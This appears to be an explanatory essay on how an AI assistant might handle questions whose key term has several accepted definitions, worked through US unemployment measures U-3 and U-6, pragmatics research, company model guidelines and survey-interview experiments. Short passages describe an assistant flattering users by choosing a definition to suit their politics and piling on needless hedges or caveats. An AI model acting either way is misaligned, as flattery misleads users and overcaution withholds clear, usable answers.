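# When an AI assistant should point out that a term has more than one definition

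## Terms with several definitions and four ways to answer

Many quantities people ask about have one name but several accepted definitions. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six versions of the unemployment rate every month, and the highest is more than four times the lowest. Someone who asks an AI assistant "What is the US unemployment rate?" hasn't said which one they want and may well not know there are six. The assistant can give one number, or it can bring up the definition unasked. Raising the definition every time would be tiresome, but never raising it would leave some users with a correct answer to a question they didn't mean to ask.

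A request has *definitional ambiguity* when one of its terms has two or more accepted definitions and nothing in the request shows which one the user means. Each definition under which the request makes sense is a *reading* of the request.

### Six official unemployment rates

The unemployment rate in the headlines is U-3, which counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available to take one and have actively looked for one in the past four weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats U-3 as its official measure and publishes five others that are narrower or broader. The broadest, U-6, also includes people who want a job and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks (the "marginally attached"), and people who work part time because they cannot get full-time hours.

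The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026) has all six for May 2026, adjusted for the season:

| Measure | Whom it counts | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for 15 weeks or longer | 1.8% |
| U-2 | People who lost a job or finished a temporary one | 2.0% |
| U-3 | All unemployed people (the official rate) | 4.3% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus "discouraged workers", who have stopped looking for reasons to do with the job market | 4.6% |
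| U-5 | U-4 plus everyone else who is marginally attached | 5.3% |
| U-6 | U-5 plus part-timers who want full-time work | 8.1% |

Without the seasonal adjustment, U-3 for the same month is 4.1% and U-6 is 7.7%, so even "U-3 in May" has two accepted values.

Both rates fell over the summer. For August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports a U-3 of 4.1%, with 7.0 million people unemployed, 1.7 million marginally attached and 4.4 million working part time because they could not get full-time hours. These counts are enough to calculate U-6. If 7.0 million people are 4.1% of the labor force (everyone working or unemployed), the labor force is about 171 million. U-6 includes the marginally attached in both its numerator and its denominator, so it is (7.0 + 1.7 + 4.4) / (171 + 1.7), or about 7.6%.

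U-6 counts 6.1 million more people than U-3, and 4.4 million of them have jobs. Calling U-6 the "real" unemployment rate can therefore mislead, because it measures how much work people are short of, including people who are employed.

By November 2026, U-3 was down to 4.0%. In *A weakening labor market* (2026), a commentary for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, Elise Gould attributed the fall to workers leaving the labor force. A person who gives up looking for work drops out of U-3 at once but can stay in U-6 for up to a year as marginally attached. The number of part-timers who wanted full-time work fell by 8% that month, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics had put the October count at 4.8 million, so the drop was a little under 400,000 people, which takes about 0.2 points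 off U-6 and doesn't change U-3. Gould, looking at people who had left the labor force, saw a weaker labor market in the November report, while an economist whom Marketplace interviewed, looking at part-timers who wanted full-time work, saw a sign of the job market warming up.

### Four possible replies

Suppose the user asks the question with the May figures as the newest available. The assistant has four replies to choose from.

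The assistant can say, "The US unemployment rate is 4.3%." This is a *silent assumption*, an answer that uses one definition without mentioning that there are others. Journalists often do this. For example, the summary of PBS News' *Economy 'closer to 1920s' than we should be comfortable with, economist warns* (2026) gives November's rate as 4% without naming a definition. This usually does no harm because most people expect U-3, which the St. Louis Fed's *Geographic differences in unemployment definitions* (2026) describes as the most familiar of the six definitions and the one that the media and policymakers use most. But a user who had the broader measure in mind gets a number about half the size of the one they wanted and has no reason to suspect it.

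With a *stated assumption*, the assistant still gives a single answer but adds which definition it used: "The US unemployment rate was 4.3% in May 2026. That counts people who have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks." Every user has to read one more sentence. A user who wanted U-6 also has to notice that the answer uses a different definition and ask again.

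To save users that trouble, the assistant can give a *multiple-reading answer*, which answers the question separately for each plausible reading: "In May 2026 the official rate, which counts people without a job who are looking for one, was 4.3%. A broader rate, which adds people who want a job but have stopped looking and part-timers who want full-time work, was 8.1%." This answer is about a third longer than the stated assumption, and users have to work out which number they need, even if they only wanted the headline figure.

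The assistant can instead ask a *clarifying question* to learn which definition the user means before giving the unemployment rate: "Do you want the official rate, which counts only people looking for work, or the broader one, which adds people who have stopped looking and part-timers who want full-time work?" The user gets no figure until they reply, and someone who has never heard of the distinction may not know how to answer.

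An *unrequested clarification* is any definition or clarifying question that the user did not ask for. All of these replies except the silent assumption contain one.

### When the ambiguity is material

Ambiguity in a term's definition is usually harmless. If a user asks whether US unemployment was above 10% in May 2026, the answer is no under all six definitions, and a paragraph about marginally attached workers would waste their time. An unrequested clarification in such a case is a *false alarm*. An ambiguity is *material* when the plausible readings give answers different enough to affect what the user believes or does.

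The word "plausible" in that definition rules out some accepted measures. U-1 is one of them, because hardly anyone who asks for "the unemployment rate" means the share of the labor force that has been out of work for 15 weeks or more. The gap between 1.8% and 4.3% is therefore no reason to mention U-1. People who follow the job market do sometimes want U-6, however. *Looking Beyond the Headline Unemployment Rate* (2026), from the US think tank Demos, recommends it to readers with the question "Is everyone who has a job working as much as they want to be?" A user who wants to know how many people are struggling for work has a similar question in mind, however they phrase it.

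Small gaps between definitions can also matter if the question is about a change. From May 2025 to May 2026, U-3 stayed at 4.3% while U-6 rose from 7.8% to 8.1%. The answer to "Did unemployment go up over the year?" is therefore no under the official definition and yes, modestly, under the broad one. State rankings can also change with the definition. On the St. Louis Fed's maps, high U-3 rates show up in the South-Central states, while high U-6 rates are concentrated in the West and a few other states. A charity deciding where to open a job center could pick a different part of the country depending on which map it used.

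Many measures besides unemployment, such as trading volume, have more than one definition, and users rarely say what they plan to do with a number. The assistant usually has to judge whether the ambiguity matters based on what people who ask that question tend to want the number for.

### What definitional ambiguity is not

Three other problems look similar and call for different treatment.

The question "Is US unemployment high?" is *vague* because there is no sharp boundary at which a rate becomes high. No agency publishes competing definitions of "high" for the assistant to choose between, so the useful reply is a figure with something to compare it to. The word "unemployment" also has more than one definition, and an assistant could address either problem and miss the other.

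The term in "How much unemployment benefit would I get?" is clear enough, so explaining what "benefit" means wouldn't help the user. The assistant needs to know which state the user lives in and what they earned. It may well have to ask, and its reply can look just like a clarifying question about definitions, although it is asking about the user's circumstances.

Then there is *uncertainty about the facts*. Gould noted that in its November report, the Bureau cut its earlier job counts by 57,000 for September and 21,000 for October. The Bureau revised these estimates without changing what counts as a job. Better data reduces this uncertainty, but even a perfect census of every American adult would still give a higher rate for U-6 than for U-3, and both would be correct.

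This last distinction matters most for how an assistant words its replies, because "I may be wrong" and "this counts only people looking for work" can both sound cautious. "I may be wrong" is a *hedge*, meaning wording that weakens a claim or warns about it, whether or not it tells the user anything specific. Here it lowers the user's trust in 4.3%, which is a sound figure, without telling them about the 8.1%. "This counts only people looking for work" tells the user what the figure measures without casting doubt on it. An assistant that responds to a term with several definitions by giving a general warning has arguably done worse than one that said nothing.

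### How common ambiguous questions are

The best-known count of ambiguous questions comes from Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*. They took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google from an existing collection, in which researchers assumed each question had a single answer. They paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When the workers found several, they wrote a version of the question for each answer, changing only enough wording to make that answer the only one.

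Over half of the questions in the development and test portions of the dataset had more than one answer. The share was 47% in the larger training portion, where only one worker looked at each question and probably missed some answers. The test portion had the highest share, 56%, but it over-samples difficult questions. About half is therefore a fair estimate for factual searches that Wikipedia can answer.

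Much less of this ambiguity is about definitions. Min and colleagues sorted 100 of the development items by type of ambiguity, and an item could have more than one type. In 39%, it was unclear which event the question meant. For example, a Harry Potter film premiered on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. In 23%, it was unclear which person or thing the question meant, as with two football players named Clay Matthews who have different career totals. In 13%, the answer depended on when the user asked, as with the release date of the "new" season of a television series.

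None of the dataset's categories covers rival definitions of a measure. The nearest is "properties", at 27%, where the example is the number of episodes in a season of an animated series, which is 25, or 26 with a special episode included. As with U-3 and U-6, the count depends on whom or what one includes. But the category boundaries are not strict. The "events" category includes a question about the season in which two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* get married, with one answer for an informal marriage and another for the legal one, and that could just as well be a dispute over what "married" means. So the dataset gives no usable rate for definitional ambiguity. It gives none for material ambiguity either, because its rules make a question ambiguous when a film's premiere and general release are twelve days apart, though few people asking when the film came out would care about the difference.

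It does show how hard ambiguity is to see. The workers found many of the second answers only after reading a page or more of Wikipedia, and two workers given the same question often listed different answers. Their agreement was 60.8 on a scale to 100 that penalizes both missing and surplus answers. A more recent paper, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), distinguishes questions that are unclear on their face, such as "Who won?", from questions that read as complete and that only a person who knows the subject can tell have several meanings. It separates both from open questions, such as "What are some ways to look for a job?", which have one meaning but any number of good answers. "What is the US unemployment rate?" reads as complete, and nothing in its grammar or wording shows that it has several meanings.

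Researchers also disagree about what to do with such questions once they have found them. Min and colleagues had systems produce every answer with its own version of the question, in effect a multiple-reading answer, because they did not want to prolong the user's search with further questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead supplies a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions, on the reasoning that the user's response will help identify the intended reading. Neither dataset is designed around the simpler options of answering under the most likely reading, with or without a brief note saying so.

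### The decision

An assistant that receives a request like the one about unemployment, or a person judging its reply, first has to notice the ambiguity, which takes knowledge of the subject. The next step is to work out the answer under each plausible reading and consider whether the differences would change what the user believes or does. If they wouldn't, the assistant can simply answer. Otherwise, it has to choose among the replies, weighing the risk of misleading the user against the length and delay that each reply adds, a tension that the philosopher Paul Grice captured in his maxims of conversation. It also has to word the reply so that the user understands it, because a user who has never heard of the six measures learns very little from "4.3% (U-3)".

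## What cooperative conversation and developers' rules require

The standard account of how much a speaker should say comes from Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Grice argued that people treat a conversation as a joint activity with a purpose, and expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. He called this the *cooperative principle* and spelled it out in four groups of maxims. Quantity covers how much a speaker says, Quality whether it is true and backed by evidence, Relation whether it is relevant, and Manner whether it is clear, brief and orderly. To illustrate Quantity, Grice wrote that someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

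Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. For most questions, a single answer meets both requirements. When a term has more than one definition, the requirements conflict because the assistant doesn't know which purpose it is serving. "4.3%" is too little for a user who wants to know how many people are short of work, while a paragraph about U-3 and U-6 is too much for a user filling in the official rate on a spreadsheet. Both users typed the same question, so the assistant has to send them the same reply.

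The other maxims don't resolve the conflict. Either choice satisfies Quality, since both figures are true. Under Manner, speakers should avoid ambiguity but also be brief. Whether U-6 is relevant depends on what the user is trying to find out, which the assistant doesn't know. The linguist Laurence Horn made this conflict the center of the theory in "Toward a New Taxonomy for Pragmatic Inference" (1984). He kept Quality and reduced the rest to two principles that limit each other, to say as much as one can and to say no more than one must. He did not specify how to weigh them against each other.

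Grice knew that his maxims could clash. In one of his examples, a man planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is less informative than he needs, but he can infer that the speaker doesn't know the town and won't guess. A user who reads "4.3%" gets no similar sign that the answer leaves something out.

### What an unneeded qualification suggests

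Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, speakers should say as much as is needed and no more. He was less sure of the second part, because saying too much might waste time without being uncooperative. But he also pointed out that extra information can mislead, because listeners assume there is a point to it.

A true reply can mislead through *implicature*, Grice's term for what a listener infers beyond the speaker's words by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Suppose a user asks whether US unemployment was above 10% in May 2026, and the assistant replies, "No, not by the official measure." The user assumes that the assistant mentioned the official measure because another measure gives a different answer, and concludes that unemployment was above 10% on a broader count. But even U-6, the broadest government measure, was 8.1%, so a plain "no" would have left the user better informed.

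Eye-tracking experiments show how quickly people draw this kind of inference. Julie Sedivy and colleagues (1999) had listeners look at a set of objects while following spoken instructions such as "Pick up the tall glass." When the set also included a short glass, listeners tended to look at the tall glass before the speaker had finished the noun, even though another tall object was present. The listeners took "tall" as a sign that the speaker was distinguishing between the two glasses. Paul Engelhardt, Karl Bailey and Fernanda Ferreira (2006) studied descriptions with more detail than the listener needed, such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box" when there is only one apple. Speakers over-described almost a third of the time, and listeners rated such descriptions no worse than concise ones. But the listeners' eye movements suggested that the extra words had confused them.

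Apples on towels are very different from labor statistics, so these results are only suggestive. They do give a reason to distrust testing an assistant by asking users whether its replies contained too much. People may not object to an unnecessary qualification even when it has sent them looking for a distinction that doesn't matter.

What an assistant leaves out can also carry an implicature. If a user asks, "Did unemployment go up over the year to May 2026?" and the assistant says "No", the user will reasonably infer that people were no shorter of work than before. U-3 had not changed, but U-6 had gone up. In "Preventing False Inferences" (1984), Aravind Joshi, Bonnie Webber and Ralph Weischedel argued that a computer system that answers questions should change or add to its planned answer, even a truthful and informative one, if it has reason to believe the answer will lead the user to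 a conclusion it knows to be false. They also recognized that a system can't check every conclusion a user might draw, and shouldn't try.

Their rule works for both of the unemployment questions. A bare "no" is safe in the 10% case because what the user would naturally infer from it is true. In the year-on-year case, the natural inference is false, or at least doubtful, and adding a clause about the broader measure prevents it. The rule is harder to apply to "What is the US unemployment rate?", because what the user infers from 4.3% depends on why they wanted the figure.

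### Understanding that is good enough for the purpose

Grice's maxims apply to one contribution at a time. The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues studied how two people make sure that a contribution has been understood, a process they called *grounding*. In "Contributing to Discourse" (1989), Clark and Edward Schaefer proposed that the two people continue this process until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. The standard is higher when more is at stake. Someone listening to an anecdote may just nod, but a caller who gets a telephone number from an operator will often repeat the digits, because one wrong digit makes the number useless.

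Partners also try to limit their combined effort. In "Grounding in Communication" (1991), Clark and Susan Brennan divided that effort into several kinds, including producing a message, understanding it, waiting for a reply and repairing a mistake, and showed that the amount of each varies with the medium. Typed chat with an assistant divides the effort in an unusual way. A human expert who explains all six unemployment measures has to do the talking, which discourages long explanations. An assistant can produce the same text with almost no effort, so nearly all the effort falls on the reader, and the assistant lacks the expert's reason to be brief.

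Misunderstandings in chat should be easy to correct with a follow-up message, provided someone notices them. If a user asks for colleges in Rochester, meaning the city in New York, and gets a list from Minnesota, they can spot the error from the names. The error is harder to spot when a user wants the U-6 unemployment rate and gets 4.3%, which is the rate under a different definition, because the number looks plausible for either.

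In "Asking Questions and Influencing Answers" (1991), a chapter about surveys, Clark and Michael Schober explained why people are unlikely to check what a word means. Respondents rely on a *presumption of interpretability*, that is, they assume that whoever wrote a question chose words they would understand. They therefore take ordinary words in their ordinary sense and don't ask. If the survey uses a technical definition of a word, the respondent can answer a different question without either side noticing. Survey experiments have since measured how often that happens.

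With an AI assistant, the user asks the question, and the presumption applies twice. The user writes "unemployment rate" and expects the assistant to take it in the obvious sense, then reads "4.3%" and assumes the assistant meant the same thing by the term.

The presumption gives limited support to answering with U-3, the conventional sense of "the unemployment rate". In everyday speech, a person who wants a job but gave up looking two months ago is surely unemployed, yet U-3 leaves that person out. A user who asks "What is the unemployment rate?" probably wants U-3, but one who asks "How many Americans are unemployed?" may be using the everyday word and would be surprised by the official definition. Answering with U-3 without comment is therefore easier to justify for the first question than for the second.

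### Volunteering more than the question asked

People often answer a yes/no question with more than a yes or a no, and research on these over-informative replies shows that the asker's apparent purpose influences them. For a 1979 paper, "Responding to Indirect Speech Acts", Clark had callers telephone liquor stores and ask whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than five dollars. Some callers first said that they wanted to buy some bourbon, and others that they had five dollars to spend. Merchants were more likely to volunteer the exact price to the first group. A caller with five dollars only needs to know whether that is enough, whereas someone shopping for bourbon probably wants the price.

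People adjust how precise they are in the same way. Jean-Baptiste van der Henst, Laure Carles and Dan Sperber (2002) had experimenters ask strangers for the time. Most people rounded to the nearest five minutes, including more than half of those with digital watches, who could have read out the exact minute more easily. Far fewer rounded when the asker mentioned that their own watch was wrong. The strangers were willing to do a little extra work to leave out a detail the asker didn't need, but they gave it when it mattered.

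Robert Hawkins and colleagues formally modeled this behavior in "Why Do You Ask?" (2015). In their model, the answerer infers from the question what the questioner probably wants to know, then favors answers that are informative about that. The model reproduces the bourbon result without a separate rule about volunteering information. On this view, the literal question is mainly evidence about the questioner's goal, and extra information is worth adding if it serves a goal that the question makes likely.

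Polina Tsvilodub and colleagues ran a closely related test on people and language models in "Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines" (2023). In one scenario, a customer asks for iced tea at a bar that has none but does have iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. People tended to offer the iced coffee and leave out the wine. When the researchers asked the same question in a different situation, people mentioned different alternatives. Most of the language models did not adjust and tended to include irrelevant options. GPT-3 came close to the human pattern only when the prompt included a worked example that explained the reasoning. Models have improved too much since then for the result to describe current assistants, but the human answers are still a useful standard.

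Applied to unemployment, that standard favors mentioning U-6 but not U-1. U-6 is like the iced coffee, a near substitute that a fair number of people who ask the question would be glad to hear about, while U-1 is like the Chardonnay. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because a bartender can see the customer and has a good idea why people ask for iced tea, while an assistant may have only one typed line to go on.

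Researchers have also proposed additions to Grice's list for conversations with machines. In "Human-AI Interactions Through a Gricean Lens" (2021), Lisa Panfili and colleagues had 23 people talk to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and discuss how it went. Participants complained about getting too little information but not about getting too much. They strongly disliked it when Alexa started an exchange or made an unrequested suggestion, and the researchers proposed a further maxim, Priority, under which the human's initiative comes first. The evidence is thin because the study was small and used a 2021 voice device, but it suggests that users may accept a definition inside the answer more readily than an invitation to discuss definitions.

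In "Language Models in Dialogue", Erik Miehling and colleagues (2024) added two maxims: Benevolence, which concerns harmful content, and Transparency, under which a model should be open about the limits of what it knows and can do. Neither fits definitional ambiguity very well. An assistant that reports U-3 hasn't reached a limit of its knowledge, and it can be open about its limits without mentioning that it chose a definition.

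### OpenAI's guideline

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has a guideline called "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Under this guideline, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and look for the missing information in the conversation or in outside sources before asking the user. It should attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear. OpenAI adds that a trivial question may waste the user's time, and that the assistant may do better to make an assumption the user can correct.

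OpenAI's examples are more specific than the principle. When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the assistant to list colleges in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant a different Rochester. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" counts as a violation. When a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the assistant should ask which team they mean or give a comprehensive answer, because baseball teams in San Francisco and Japan and a football team in New York share the name. Guessing San Francisco counts as a violation, but if the assistant's memory shows that the user is a San Francisco fan, it can give that roster.

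Depending on the circumstances, OpenAI approves of stating an assumption, asking a clarifying question, answering for more than one reading, or making an assumption silently. It doesn't explain why it treats Rochester and the Giants differently. The most likely explanation is that one Rochester is a much better guess than the other, while no team called the Giants stands out as much. If so, "What is the US unemployment rate?" seems closer to the Rochester case, because U-3, like Rochester, New York, is the much better guess.

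The two cases differ in how the assistant can tell the user which meaning it used. "Rochester, New York" is enough, because anyone who meant Minnesota will immediately understand it. The label "U-3" is shorter but doesn't explain itself, so the assistant has to add a sentence saying whom the rate counts.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks for a piece of Python to be rewritten in JavaScript, with nothing but code in the output. The assistant doesn't know where the code will run, but OpenAI counts asking as a violation. The answer OpenAI recommends includes a code comment saying that the program is for Node.js, so the developer gets working code in the right format and can see what the assistant assumed.

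OpenAI's separate guideline on expressing uncertainty has a rule of thumb close to the definition of material ambiguity: the assistant should communicate uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence the user's behavior. The guideline also counts ambiguity about what the user is asking as a kind of uncertainty, which causes trouble because the rest of its advice is mostly about facts. For numbers the assistant is unsure of, it recommends approximate terms, round figures and sometimes a range. An assistant that followed this advice for unemployment might say "somewhere between 4% and 8%". That would be wrong because neither figure is uncertain. They are rates under different definitions, and no accepted definition puts the rate at 6%.

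OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Definitional ambiguity doesn't fit this scale, because "4.3%" can be a confident right answer for one user and, in effect, a confident wrong answer for another. Hedging with "I think it's about 4.3%" gives the first user a worse answer and barely helps the second. If the assistant says whom the rate counts, the first user still gets a confident right answer, and the second gets a correct answer to a related question and can tell that it isn't the question they meant.

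One of OpenAI's examples shows how easy it is to misjudge why two numbers differ. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer is 6,972,807, an estimate for January 2025 based on United Nations data. The rejected answer is 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, which OpenAI says is probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher, and Paraguay's population grows by little more than 1% a year. Most of the gap must come from how the two sources arrived at their numbers, and choosing the more recent figure doesn't resolve that.

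### The October 2026 version

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and removed guidance written for older models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision, which reorganized the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection called "consider context carefully".

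The substance of the guideline on assumptions and questions survived, whether or not its title and examples did. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and reported that the model should now cover all its bases, where possible, if a question is ambiguous, and seek clarification as needed. The title had already varied. Mowshowitz's list of rules from an earlier version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives it as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", without the opening words about uncertainty.

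If Mowshowitz's paraphrase is close to the wording, the emphasis has changed. In 2025 the normal response to ambiguity was to make a best guess and state the assumption behind it. Covering all the bases sounds more like a multiple-reading answer. Taken literally, it would mean giving all six unemployment rates, so the assistant still has to decide which readings are plausible enough to cover.

OpenAI's revised Spec also warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant does this if it concludes that the user must be interested in hardship and reports 8.1% without explaining the choice. The Spec also tells the model not to infer that a user wants a particular perspective just from what it thinks they would like to hear, as Newsroom America reports. Definitions often have a political lean. A user who has been complaining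 about the economy might welcome U-6, and one who has been praising the government might welcome U-3, but neither opinion is good evidence of which measure the user is asking about. An assistant that picks the definition to match the user's opinion is flattering them, even if the figure is accurate.

All of this describes OpenAI's aims. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

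### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, relies more on judgment and less on worked cases. It asks the company's model, Claude, to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to look for the most plausible interpretation of what the user wants. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving one could be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

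The constitution also asks Claude to volunteer useful information. A user who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. The equivalent for unemployment is to answer with U-3 and mention that a broader rate gives a different result. But the constitution also treats needless caveats as a fault. Askell and colleagues reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

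They tell Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". How often Claude should ask depends on what "genuine" means. It probably means that no interpretation is clearly the most plausible. If it covered every term with two accepted definitions, Claude would have to question everyone who asks about unemployment, which can't be what people who object to hedging everything intended. On the narrower reading, Claude and OpenAI's models should treat the Giants example the same way, and both should give an answer about Rochester.

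Askell and colleagues also have an argument against a fixed rule such as "always state the definition". They worry that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where it doesn't help can change the model's broader behavior. Their example is a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, which might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A model trained to attach a definition to every number could learn the same thing about itself. Askell and colleagues concede that rules make behavior more predictable and violations easier to spot. Without a rule, someone who has to judge thousands of replies would lose those advantages.

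### Whether the principles can decide anything

One objection is that "say enough" and "don't say too much" can together justify any reply, as can "volunteer useful information" and "avoid needless caveats". An assistant could defend mentioning U-6 as forthcoming or leaving it out as concise. The philosopher Wayne Davis made a version of this objection to Grice in *Implicature* (1998), arguing that the maxims are too loose and conflict too often to yield the specific inferences Grice wanted to derive from them.

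The objection is partly right. But there are a good many cases in which the principles all point the same way:

| Situation | Example | What the principles support |
|---|---|---|
| Every plausible reading gives the same answer | "Was US unemployment above 10% in May 2026?" | A plain answer, because a qualification would suggest a difference that doesn't exist |
| The context shows which reading the user means | A known San Francisco fan asks for the Giants' roster | An answer under that reading, with no question |
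| The assistant answers under a less usual reading | It gives 8.1% as "the unemployment rate" | Naming the definition, because the user will presume the usual one |
| No reading stands out and the answers have nothing in common | A stranger asks for the Giants' roster | A clarifying question or a multiple-reading answer |
| A wrong guess leads to something hard to undo | An agent is about to send grants to the states with the highest unemployment | A clarifying question before it acts |

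In every row, they also rule out a vague hedge such as "Figures may vary depending on the definition".

The hard case is a question with one reading that is clearly the most likely and another that a minority of users want, where the two answers differ materially and nothing in the reply would alert the minority to the difference. "What is the US unemployment rate?" is an example. The principles rule out a clarifying question here, because it would delay the majority over a distinction they don't need and OpenAI's Rochester example forbids it. The assistant could still give the usual rate without comment, add a sentence about whom the rate counts, or give both rates. Gricean principles could justify any of the three, and so could a careful reading of either company's document.

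To choose among them, we would need to know how many of the people who ask want the other measure, how much the wrong number harms them, and how much an extra sentence burdens everyone else. None of these sources provides those quantities. OpenAI tells the model to weigh factors like these but doesn't say how large they are. More examples would help only if they covered difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in such cases. For definitions, a useful example would be a question with a strong default reading and a sizable minority reading, and it would show how large the minority has to be before the extra sentence is worth adding.

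## Whether people notice that a definition is in doubt

Survey researchers face a version of the same problem. An agency that asks "Last week, did you do any work for pay?" has an official definition of "work for pay", and the person answering may have another one in mind. Since the 1990s, the psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad have run experiments in which interviewers or computers give people such definitions without being asked. Schober and Conrad recorded how often the definitions corrected an answer, how long they took and whether people liked getting them.

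Surveys usually use *standardized interviewing*, in which interviewers read every question exactly as written and leave its interpretation to the respondent. If someone asks what "work for pay" covers, a strict interviewer repeats the question or says, "Whatever it means to you." This keeps interviewers from influencing the answers, but it also means they can't correct misunderstandings.

### Plain and awkward cases

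A researcher has to know the right answer to a question to tell whether someone has misunderstood it. For this reason, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) had people answer for fictional characters in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, using floor plans, job descriptions and shopping receipts. The 12 questions came from US government surveys, including the Current Population Survey, the source of the unemployment rate. The agencies' official definitions determined the right answers.

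Each question came with two scenarios, a *plain case* in which the facts obviously fit the question and an *awkward case* in which the answer depends on the official definition. For example, one question asks whether Pat had more than one job last week. In the plain case, Pat babysits for one family all week. In the awkward case, Pat babysits for different families on different days, which officially counts as one job because babysitters commonly have several employers.

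In *Bringing Features of Human Dialogue to Web Surveys*, Conrad, Schober and Coiner (2007) asked another question, "How many people live in this house?" The respondents had read about the Gutierrez family, two parents with two daughters. In the unclear case, one daughter, Linda, keeps her legal address at the house but stays in a college dorm except for holidays and vacations. The official definition excludes people living away at school, so the right answer is three. Someone who answers four knows the facts about the family but is using a different definition of "live".

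Everyone got equal numbers of plain and awkward cases, and a question that was plain for one person was awkward for another. Because the wording was the same, the researchers could be confident that any difference in accuracy came from how well the question fit the facts.

### Definitions over the telephone

For the 2004 study, 55 professional interviewers from the Census Bureau telephoned 109 people in a laboratory. The interviewers had all learned the official definitions, but they never saw the scenarios, so they couldn't know which cases were awkward. Schober and colleagues trained them in five methods. Some interviewers never gave definitions, some gave them only on request, and others could also volunteer one whenever they thought the respondent needed it. Those who gave definitions either read the official text or used their own words.

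Respondents answered the plain cases almost perfectly under every method, but the results for the awkward cases were very different. The table's accuracy figures for the three intermediate methods come from a 2005 review by Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today’s and Tomorrow’s Surveys*.

| When interviewers gave definitions | Accuracy in awkward cases | Median length of interview |
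|---|---|---|
| Never | 27% | 3.41 minutes |
| On request, reading the official text | 59% | 7.83 minutes |
| On request, in their own words | 55% | 7.43 minutes |
| On request or volunteered, reading the official text | 66% | 7.62 minutes |
| On request or volunteered, in their own words | 87% | 11.47 minutes |

Without definitions, people got nearly three out of four awkward cases wrong, even though the agencies had already tested the questions and the words were ordinary ones like "job" and "furniture".

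People had some sense of when they needed help. When interviewers were allowed to give definitions, respondents asked for one in 47% of awkward cases, where the definition decided the answer, and in 16% of plain ones. They still didn't ask in more than half of the awkward cases. Respondents whose interviewers volunteered definitions asked about as often as those whose interviewers waited, so getting definitions unasked didn't teach people to request them.

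A definition helped only if it covered the point in doubt. In 46 awkward cases, the interviewer gave accurate information about parts of the definition that were irrelevant to the scenario. Respondents got 33% of those right, barely better than the 27% with no definition. The cases were few and not randomly assigned, but the result is what one would expect. Similarly, a note about seasonal adjustment doesn't help a user who wants the unemployment rate to include people stuck in part-time work.

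Interviews were more accurate when interviewers volunteered definitions in their own words, but they lasted more than three times as long as strictly standardized ones. Some of the extra time was useful, but interviewers who couldn't see the scenarios also explained terms to people who had already understood them. About 44% of the extra talk was about plain cases, based on the word counts that Schober and colleagues report.

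Across the five methods, accuracy was on average about seven percentage points higher for each additional minute. This rate partly reflects the design, because the researchers designed half of the cases to be awkward. They tested the methods in the top and bottom rows of the table in 1996 and the other three in 1998. The rise from 27% to 87% therefore compares groups from the same year, but the apparent advantage of the interviewers' own words over the official text (87% against 66%) compares groups from different years.

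Schober and colleagues then asked 11 other interviewers from the same center to work as they normally did. Their 21 respondents got 98% of plain cases right and 36% of awkward ones. These interviewers departed from the script in about a fifth of the questions, mostly to ask a follow-up question that gave away part of the definition. When they did, accuracy in awkward cases rose to 79%. The most experienced interviewers got the least accurate answers. They also tended to stick to the script more, although in such a small group that tendency could be chance.

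### Why people don't ask

People may not ask what "bedroom" means because admitting to an interviewer that they don't know is awkward, or because it doesn't occur to them that the meaning could be in doubt. Conrad and colleagues separated these explanations by moving the survey to a computer, where people could click for a definition without anyone judging them.

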